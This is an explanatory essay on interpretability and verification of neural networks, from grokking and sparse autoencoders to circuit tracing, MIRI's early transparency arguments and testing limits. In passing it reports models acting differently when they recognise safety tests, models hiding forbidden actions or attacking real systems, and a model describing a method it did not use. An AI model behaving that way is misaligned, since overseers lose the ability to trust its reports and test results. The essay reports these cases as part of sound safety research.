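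The experiment also showed that the network was learning long before its test scores improved. The network first memorised its training pairs, then failed on other pairs for thousands of rounds of training before it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues followed the five frequencies and found that the circular method had been growing from about round 1,400, while the test scores stayed flat. The scores jumped only after about round 9,400, as the network shed what it had memorised.

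This one network refutes the claim that weights never contain anything a person can understand. But it is a favourable case, because the task has one right answer and the mathematics of circles was already known. There is no known formula for writing a poem. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use larger mechanisms and more of them.

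Not every network trained to add uses quite the same method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. An engineer who understands one network therefore can't assume that the same explanation fits another.

Networks learned multiplication modulo a prime, but their activity looked much messier. It seemed to involve every frequency, and researchers suspected a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent mess to analysis with the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 2 is 3², so 6 × 2 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent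 instead of by size, a few clean frequencies appeared.

### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Researchers don't know in advance which concepts to look for in a language model. The obvious way to find them is to check what each individual unit, or neuron, responds to, but some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One famous neuron in an early image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them has been superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by having concepts share neurons.

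Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts. The pair of outputs (1, 0) could stand for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for boats, which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. To check for a concept, later layers multiply the outputs by its direction, add the results and replace anything below zero with zero. If a picture shows only a cat, cats score 1 and the other two score zero. If it shows a cat and a car, both score 0.5 and boats score zero, so the signal is weaker but still correct. If it shows all three, the outputs cancel and every concept scores zero. The scheme works well when few concepts appear together, which is usually the case because most concepts are absent from most pictures and sentences. But the first neuron's output changes for cats, cars and boats alike, so it would be confusing to anyone who studied it alone.

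Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer of the model using a much longer list of possible features, then rebuilds the original activity from those features. Training penalises it for inaccurate rebuilding and for using many features at once. Given the activity of the two neurons above, a good autoencoder would find three features, one each for cats, cars and boats. People or another AI model can then label each feature by examining the texts or pictures that switch it on.

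This produces many features that people can recognise, but they leave out much of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activity of one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there, its predictions usually become as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers on autoencoders often made this decline look small because they reported it on a scale that hid how hard the last improvements in prediction are to achieve. The estimate is also for only one layer, and following a computation through the model requires replacing several.

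Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted its approach. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activity from a few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but on the whole they didn't. Attempts to make a model forget chosen knowledge also went poorly. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things it hadn't thought to look for. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a post in which the team reported the negative results and gave such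 work lower priority.

### Tracing a language model's answers

Even a complete list of a model's features would not explain how one feature leads to another. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from features instead of neurons. For each prompt they studied, they drew a diagram of the features that influenced each other and the answer. They then altered those features in the original model to check whether the effects matched the diagram.

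For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which led in turn to Austin, which suggests that the model had not just memorised the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model could also prepare for a word several steps ahead, even though it produces one word at a time. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, a candidate for the final word, "rabbit", was active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

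Perhaps the most useful result for anyone who trusts a chatbot's explanations came from asking a model to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, which works if the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, since only one of them ends in 5. When asked how it had done this, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

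The model gave the right answer and correctly described the method taught in school, but the diagram didn't show the model using that method. One likely reason is that it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain their own working, but learned to add by being corrected until its totals were right. Nothing in that training required its description to match its method. Asking the model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

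These successes came from a minority of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their methods gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured only part of what the model had done. Understanding the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words also took hours of human work. They had chosen the prompts themselves, and understanding one prompt may reveal little about another, so the quarter isn't an estimate of how much of the model they understood.

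Studying one prompt at a time also avoids a problem that remains when researchers try to read the whole model at once. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features must share the limited space through which layers communicate. The weights can therefore show a strong connection between two features that never appear together, and that connection may do nothing useful or even slightly harm the model. Anyone who took every strong connection for part of the algorithm would be badly misled. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model so they could tell these connections from the useful ones.

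### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too soon. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, found an image network in which a detector for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no later neuron retrieves it and calls that reading an error.

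Cammarata blames much of the apparent disorder on weak tools and on the design of one old image model. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of the original model, but they could make sense of 99 to 100 per cent after changes to the design, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had estimated that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, though for a different model and with cruder tools.

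Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would count one. Cammarata admits that the figures change with such choices and doesn't want anyone to rely on them too much.

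Prediction is a fairer test, because a description that merely sounds good will fail it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That may not be very hard if the neuron responds to something unusual, such as references to Colorado. In a more demanding test, the second model had to simulate a neuron's strong activity word by word. After the real neuron was switched off, substituting the simulated activity repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several distinct functions.

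The earlier confusion may have come partly from studying what makes a neuron respond and neglecting its effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

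Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the J-lens, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change to the activity in the middle of a model would affect the words the model produces, averaged over many places in many texts. Researchers can then link words to activity that has not yet become text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of those places contributed mostly noise. An improved version that largely discards them is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

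The argument about neurons is not settled. Turner and colleagues still assumed in August 2026 that neurons are polysemantic. In November, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) admired the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but noted that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether its methods apply to their unpublished designs. Even if they do, labelling neurons is only a start, because units can do things together that none can do alone. The three-unit spam filter described earlier did this, and a large language model has far more units to combine.

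### How research teams judge the field

The most experienced teams now focus less on explaining whole models and more on using what they can already explain. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team, which includes Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reported real but partial progress, with some useful applications to safety, and said that anything close to complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. It now prefers projects with a measurable result, such as the work on Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize when it is being tested. It does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and money.

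Some readers thought the team was aiming too low. One commenter argued that researchers who choose projects for their foreseeable benefits are less likely to make deep discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have fared under such a rule. Another thought the disappointment had been predictable for years and blamed the field for admiring a few leading figures too much. A third replied to the first that most progress comes in small steps. OpenAI's researchers have tried to make the larger task easier by changing the networks. In their 2025 work on sparse circuits, they trained small models with most weights held at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to follow.

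Anthropic's team also changed its priorities in 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how models work, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding out why it misbehaved. One reason is that the reasoning models write out is becoming a less complete guide to what they compute. Another is that the company has had to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the outcome of such an investigation can depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

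Despite the change of aim, the research can help an investigator work out why a model gave one wrong answer, by finding the responsible features and altering them, as Goel and colleagues did. It is much harder to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Amodei wrote in 2025 that businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour. Understanding a few mechanisms is not enough to set those limits. Nanda and colleagues could remove everything outside their explanation from the addition network, and its performance improved. Nobody can yet do that with a large language model, where researchers understand some of the mechanisms and don't know how many others there are.

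## Would hand-written AI have been easier to understand?

Many of the first writers on AI safety thought developers should build AI from parts that people could read, rather than train a large network and then try to work out what it does.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised this view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but inspecting its workings as well gives people more ways to check it. Systems built on logic are usually easier to inspect than systems that learn statistical patterns, although statistical systems are more widely used. Muehlhauser called this "one common view" because he couldn't identify a consensus, and he ended with three doubts about it.

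In symbolic AI, people write a system's knowledge as rules and logical statements. A medical program might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". If the program suggests meningitis, a doctor can look up the rule and dispute it. A network trained on hospital records may learn the same connection, but its weights won't contain a rule the doctor can read. Muehlhauser quoted engineers and AI researchers who had been making this comparison for decades, including one who wrote in 1988 that a theory expressed as logical axioms is "open to examination".

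He also quoted a passage by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that instead contrasts different kinds of learning program. If a learning program uses a complicated neural network, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to understand why it made a judgement. They described a program that learns a decision tree or a Bayesian network as "much more transparent to programmer inspection". A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each leading to another question or to an answer. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, with probabilities for how they depend on one another. Both can be learned from data, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky weren't objecting to learning as such.

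The debate between supporters of logic and supporters of neural networks was much older, and people who wanted to understand intelligence had sometimes favored networks. In an introduction to Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Patrick Winston described researchers who wanted a simple, compact explanation of intelligence and hoped to get it from neural networks. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), Yudkowsky described connectionism, the neural network side of the debate, as the idea that nobody can explicitly program intelligence.

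### Two different complaints about networks

Yudkowsky attacked this division in a blog post of 17 November 2008. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarises the post as saying that logical and connectionist AI are just two designs out of many. Yudkowsky described a neural network as a system of adjustable numbers that training moves step by step towards better performance, and thought its promoters had left out the mathematics to make it sound like a rebellion. He called networks easier to analyse in one respect, because more of the work happens on the chip, where he could look at it, while a logic program depends on whatever its programmers had in mind when they typed "human" and "Socrates". He also described a running robot whose builders knew exactly how it worked. It was controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation.

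Three weeks later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky was much harsher. He recalled talking to a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it!" Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it can't be what makes a network work. He added that for the builder of an AI not to know how it works "is not good. It is bad." Even if someone did build AI that way, he said, they could not predict that anything good would come of it.

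That conversation contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that nobody will get general intelligence out of neural networks without first understanding intelligence. The second is that if somebody does, not understanding the result will be dangerous. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, and it matters more in that case.

Yudkowsky made the second claim outright and leaned heavily towards the first. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding it. He thought two of them, copying the brain part by part and rerunning evolution on an enormous computer, would eventually work. The list also included waiting for the internet to wake up and running the best neural network algorithms on a computer as powerful as the brain, but he didn't say that the neural network approach would work. He allowed that believing in such a method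 was "not necessarily false", but argued that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. A LessWrong commenter later replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that the smoke lifted it.

Developers have since built very capable systems out of networks without the theory Yudkowsky thought they needed, so the first claim now looks wrong. The balloon example doesn't weaken the second claim, because although the Montgolfiers flew, a pilot who believed that smoke lifted the balloon might have chosen a smoky fire over a hot one. In 2023, another commenter complained that people on LessWrong had gone from saying that networks couldn't work because nobody understood them to saying that nobody could trust them for the same reason. But the later position is easier to defend, and Yudkowsky had already stated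 it in 2008.

Robin Hanson's reply to the December post raised a difficulty for both claims. Hanson wrote that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that nobody masters them without mastering the details. If intelligence is like that, a designer who knew its principles perfectly might still build a system that no one could understand. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time are separate questions.

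### How the view fitted MIRI's research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its early papers describe a mind that somebody would have to design. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided general intelligence into many specialised processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

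By 2008 safety had become an explicit reason for designing AI this way. According to Hanson's summary of his position, Yudkowsky thought that people could infer little about a machine's values once it was strong from its values while it was weak. He therefore wanted a "theoretically clean" architecture that would let people predict the machine's later values with something close to proof. He would then work out a robust set of good values and persuade AI developers to adopt both the architecture and the values. Hanson was an opponent, but Yudkowsky did not dispute this summary in his printed reply, though he disputed other parts of Hanson's post. In a public debate in 2011 Yudkowsky joked that the organisation should have called itself the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

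Based on this view, Muehlhauser's 2013 post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods, and also in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. Such techniques would have included research on how neural networks work internally, but MIRI itself worked mostly on the mathematics of reasoning and self-improving programs. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader recalled that MIRI's list of recommended courses had mentioned programming languages such as Haskell because they are well suited to checking proofs.

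These documents show that the view was consistent with the research, but not that one caused the other. MIRI expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code and wanted a guarantee that the AI's goals would stay the same when it did. That would have been a reason to look for theorems even if neural networks had been perfectly readable.

### From 200 rules to 100,000

Muehlhauser's first doubt was about size. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but he didn't know whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. A person can read 200 rules in an afternoon and, with patience, check all 19,900 pairs for conflicts. With 100,000 rules there are about five billion pairs, too many for a person to check, so a reader can no longer tell what adding another rule will do, even though each rule is still as readable as before.

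Muehlhauser thought people could at least query a large Bayesian network for its beliefs about a subject, which they couldn't necessarily do with the rules. A LessWrong reader objected that this works only if one of the network's variables represents exactly what the person is asking about and the person knows which one. Another reader replied that people can also query such networks about things that correspond to no single variable, such as how likely one thing is given another.

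A small set of rules is readable largely because of the names in it. A program with the rule "if x is human, then x is mortal" would draw the same conclusions if someone replaced "human" with G12 and "mortal" with G87 throughout, but a person reading it would be lost. Names can also mislead. One of the LessWrong readers, who thought transparency did no good at all in security reviews, warned that a function's name describes what its author first wrote it to do. Someone may since have made it do two other things, one of which occasionally fails, and reviewers who trust the name won't look for the failure. That seems too pessimistic as an argument against ever reading code, but it is a good reason not to assume that code is understood because its words are familiar.

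People can fail to understand even a very short program whose code is fully visible. One such program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 and reaches 9,232 along the way. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. In 2025, a LessWrong commenter cited it as an example of a simple statement about a simple system that people had tried and failed to prove for decades.

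Muehlhauser's second doubt was whether the type of a system reliably predicts how transparent it is. One way to test this is to turn a neural network into a decision tree, the kind of system Bostrom and Yudkowsky had recommended. The spam filter described earlier, which catches messages with a link or an attachment but not both, is small enough to do by hand. Let *s* be the number of these two features that a message has. Two units feed the output:

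first unit = *s*, or 0 if *s* is negative

second unit = *s* − 1, or 0 if that is negative

score = first unit − (2 × second unit)

Units like these, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, are called ReLUs. Each is either on or off, which makes four combinations, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off. Three are left, and they make a tree:

1. Is *s* greater than 0? If not, the score is 0.
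2. If so, is *s* greater than 1? If not, the score is *s*.
3. If it is, the score is 2 − *s*.

A message with exactly one of the two features scores 1 and goes to the spam folder. A message with neither or both scores 0. The tree gives the same answers as the network, and anyone can read it.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to convert a much wider class of networks into decision trees and concludes that this "makes the black-box understanding obsolete". *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network in which information runs only from input to output has an exactly equivalent tree, although the length of that tree is a problem.

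Every extra unit can double the number of on-and-off combinations, and each combination needs its own leaf, the point where the questions stop and the tree gives a result. In one of Aytekin's examples, the tree for a network that approximates *y* = *x*² has 16 leaves, or five after he prunes those that no input can reach. But as Aytekin acknowledges, a first layer of 64 units gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning, which would take about 585 billion years to read at one per second.

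Pruning helps enormously when a network has few inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a straight line across a flat map of all possible inputs, and 64 lines can cut a map into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 pieces. With more inputs there is more room for the cuts to cross:

| Number of inputs | Most combinations that 64 first-layer units can produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
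| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion |

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) put this to practical use. They converted small networks that drive a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart, creating only the branches that some input could reach. Every conversion took less than a minute, and the trees were quicker to check mathematically than the original networks. The researchers also proved that the tree grows only as a power of the width of the widest hidden layer, but the exponent is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of layers. The trees for the pole, which has four inputs, already grew faster than those for the car, which has two, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

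Long trees of this kind are hard to read even one branch at a time. In a doctor's decision tree, a branch might depend on whether the patient is over 65, but in a tree made from a network, it depends on whether some weighted sum of every input is above zero. For a photograph, a single branch would involve every pixel. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe how *M* neurons are enough to encode a tree with 2^*M* leaves, which makes the network the shorter of the two. Whether a system is a decision tree is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can understand it, and Muehlhauser was right to doubt his own categories.

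His third doubt was about how much a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools people use to inspect it. He raised this question about user interfaces, but it applies equally to the methods researchers have since developed for finding features inside networks. Those methods made some weights easier to understand without changing them.

### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

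If readable systems had worked as well as neural networks, people would have had little reason to accept systems they couldn't read. Muehlhauser quoted the usual view that the most predictive methods are hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and simple weighted sums are easy to interpret but predict less well. In 2016 David Gunning of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, charted this tradeoff with deep networks at one end and decision trees at the other.

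Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein, reports that Dmitry Malioutov of IBM built a neural network for a large insurance company but couldn't explain it to the client. He also offered a less accurate model made of simple rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

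The same article recounts the best-known argument for readable models, a case that the machine learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues had described in 2015. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods the team tried. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was to send home patients who also had asthma. Doctors knew this was dangerous, because asthma makes pneumonia much worse.

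The rule did reflect a real pattern in the records. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they rarely had severe complications. Suppose that 20 per cent of them would have had complications with ordinary treatment, that intensive care cut this to 5 per cent, and that the figure for other patients was 10 per cent. A program given only the results would rank asthma patients as the safer group and recommend taking away the treatment that made them safe. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rules had picked up this pattern, the networks certainly had too, although nobody could see it in them.

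The rule-based model was readable, but it still learned the same false lesson from the same records. The doctors caught the mistake because they could see the rule about asthma and knew about the condition. They might well have missed a false rule about something unfamiliar. The case also makes the networks' higher accuracy look less impressive. The team had measured how well each method predicted what happened to patients who received the hospital's usual care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed that care. A model could be more accurate under usual care and still recommend a change that would kill patients.

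The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a poor excuse for using black boxes in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of adding a second program to explain an opaque model. She would rather people design a readable model from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, readable models may have a reputation for being less accurate partly because people have put so little work into them.

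Others thought that insisting on readability would give up the main advantage of machine learning. Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, argued that one purpose of the field is to build models that learn from more features than any person could consciously consider. He also pointed out that researchers couldn't agree on what "interpretable" meant. Bornstein watched a panel of them try to define it at a workshop in 2016. They settled on simplicity, then disagreed about whether simplicity meant using the fewest features, drawing the sharpest distinctions or writing the smallest program.

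Rudin and Lipton can both be right because they have different problems in mind. A hospital's records come in columns that already have names, such as age and asthma, and a model that makes one kind of prediction from them may not need many rules. No similar list of named columns covers everything people write about, which is what a language model has to handle. Rudin's objection is therefore strong against the scoring systems that courts and hospitals use, but it gives much less reason to think that developers could have built a readable chatbot.

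### Was unreadable AI inevitable?

By 2023 "giant inscrutable matrices" had become a stock phrase for neural networks on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky and others thought the difficulty of understanding these systems was a reason to look for another kind of AI. The user 1a3orn argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that there was probably no better kind.

The argument is that general intelligence seems to need a very large number of simple connected units, and that trained matrices are the easiest to study of the known systems that fit this description. Evolution made animals intelligent by giving them more neurons, and neural networks took only a few years to overtake the specialised programs for vision, speech and translation that engineers had worked on for decades. 1a3orn says this isn't proof. Brain cells fire at different times, and in an artificial brain built from physical components,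 even reading the strength of one connection might be a huge job. A matrix performs its steps in order, and researchers can copy it, stop it and read every number.

1a3orn's most important claim is that models are hard to understand because of what they learn, not how they store it. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent an enormous range of things, including some that never existed. 1a3orn predicts that such a system would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its format, and says that people who claim otherwise are offering "fake options". 1a3orn also argues against Yudkowsky using his own principle from 2008, that mystery is in the mind of the person who is puzzled. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of Tycho Brahe's huge tables of planetary positions, but Kepler found his laws in them.

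The format probably makes a difference. A good example, which a LessWrong commenter used, is the network that learned clock arithmetic by rotating numbers around circles. A programmer could get the same answers with a single line that adds two numbers and takes the remainder. Even a perfect translation of the network's method into ordinary code would be harder to follow than that line. Cammarata's image network, whose last layer became readable after changes to its design, also suggests that the format matters.

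The commenter's opponent fairly replied that useful intelligence, unlike clock arithmetic, needs a great many facts about the world. A more realistic comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with five million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names. The opponent thought the code would be somewhat easier to understand, but not by much. 1a3orn is left with the weaker but still important claim that a better format might help a good deal, though no format would make a general intelligence short enough to read.

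In August 2025, users in another LessWrong discussion debated whether AI was always bound to be inscrutable. The person who started it asked where the readable AI that Yudkowsky had once imagined would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers had to type it in, they would be repeating Cyc, a project that has tried since the 1980s to write down common sense by hand, and nobody in the discussion thought that approach would work. If the AI learned the fact itself, the learning procedure might be short and clear, but the resulting AI could still be hard to understand, as GPT-3 is despite being produced by a short, clear procedure.

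One reply was that the early hope had been for a learning procedure that could store what it learned in a known format, with a recognisable record for each concept. There might be a billion records, and the hope had never been to read them all. Others thought this repeated the mistake that had caused the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s to fail. One of them had started out as a programmer among veterans of the expert-systems boom, and had then watched methods built on linear algebra overtake collections of rules in field after field. Another cited a result by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that a program able to learn to predict complicated sequences must itself be complicated. This rules out a short general intelligence, but a complicated program could still be organised so that people can find things in it.

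The most promising reply was to separate an AI's knowledge from its goals. An AI that knew far more than people would have knowledge they couldn't follow, however it was built, but its goals might be simple enough to read. On this view, the early researchers could have accepted a model of the world they didn't understand, as long as they had proved something about the AI's goals.

Being able to read part of a system doesn't necessarily make it safe. In a related exchange, one person argued that limiting how many steps ahead a planning program can search is more meaningful than limiting a network's computing power, because people understand what a search does. Another replied that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and that it might take fewer than the plan the designers intended. Reading a system's goals directly would avoid this problem, but today's language models have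 no separate place for goals, because the weights that make a model polite also hold unrelated knowledge, such as facts about tyres.

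## Can a neural network be verified?

Engineers who build aircraft, pacemakers and railway signals have to show that a system is safe before anyone depends on it. Many of them distrusted neural networks well before the public argument about AI risk, and Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 post on transparency for MIRI quotes several. Whitby wrote in 1996 that people can test a network on a number of cases but will normally never know exactly how it works. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that inspecting the weights tells developers little about why a network gave a particular result, and Kurd wrote in 2005 that this hindered the use of networks in safety-critical systems. Nusser wrote in 2009 that even a very accurate network makes such engineers suspicious, because nobody can feasibly prove that it will perform well on "all possible input combinations".

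Whitby, Rodvold and Kurd complained that people can't understand neural networks, whereas Nusser wanted a proof. Researchers have since shown many times that it is possible to prove things about a system nobody understands.

*AI Transparency*, a post on LessWrong, makes a stronger claim than any of the engineers did. It argues that the only way to prove a neural network safe is to try every possible input, which would take far too long. The author calls this a personal intuition and supports it with a thought experiment in which a single weight could determine whether a system is safe, and only exhaustive search would find that weight and its safe range. But a finished network has fixed weights, so anyone checking it only needs to know what it does with those weights.

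The claim is right about a checker who can send inputs to a network and read the outputs but can't look inside. However many inputs have passed, the network might still fail on one the checker hasn't tried. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state this as a general limit in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*: in the worst case, such a checker must try every input, and for a language model the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A developer with access to the weights has other options.

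### How much testing would be enough?

Testing can support a claim about how often a system fails, even though it can't show that the system never fails. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 times has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests. Engineers who see 3,000 passes and no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The same calculation gives a rule for any large number of tests without a failure:

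95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers need about three billion tests without a failure to show that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion. Aviation regulators set a limit of roughly one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would destroy an airliner. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342 years to log three billion hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network to remove the fault changes its weights, so strictly speaking the engineers then have to start counting again.

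Simulation is much faster, but it still falls far short of the testing needed. The developers of one collision-avoidance system for aircraft tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If every encounter had gone well, the rule would put the failure rate below two in a million, a limit 2,000 times the aviation figure.

The rule also assumes that engineers draw the tests independently from the situations the system will meet in use. A thousand nearly identical encounters provide little more evidence than one. A network may pass because the test pictures share some accidental feature with the training pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its safety tests and behaved better in them, so its test results were a poor sample of its behaviour elsewhere. An attacker also violates the assumption by searching for inputs that make the system fail.

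### Proving something about infinitely many inputs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. Hardware makers began using it seriously after a faulty division circuit cost Intel $500 million, and engineers have since applied it to flight controls, pacemakers and parts of operating systems. They usually verify only the most critical parts. According to MIRI, formal methods covered about a tenth of the system in one often-cited project.

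The same idea works on a neural network. This one has two inputs and two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 1

Suppose *x*₁ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and *x*₂ anything from −0.1 to 0.1. An engineer needs to know that *y* never falls below 0.5. There are infinitely many pairs of inputs, so trying them all is impossible, but the engineer can send whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. This is called interval arithmetic:

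1. The smallest possible value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The range for *x*₁ + *x*₂ is also 0.8 to 1.2.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them alone.
4. Adding them gives 1.6 to 2.4, and subtracting 1 gives 0.6 to 1.4.

A few additions prove that the output can't fall below 0.5 for any of the infinitely many inputs. The bound is sound, meaning that it includes every value the network can produce, but it is loose because it also includes values the network can't produce. Both units are always on, so the formula simplifies to *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1 and the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. The output could reach 0.6 only if *x*₂ were 0.1 in the first unit and −0.1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

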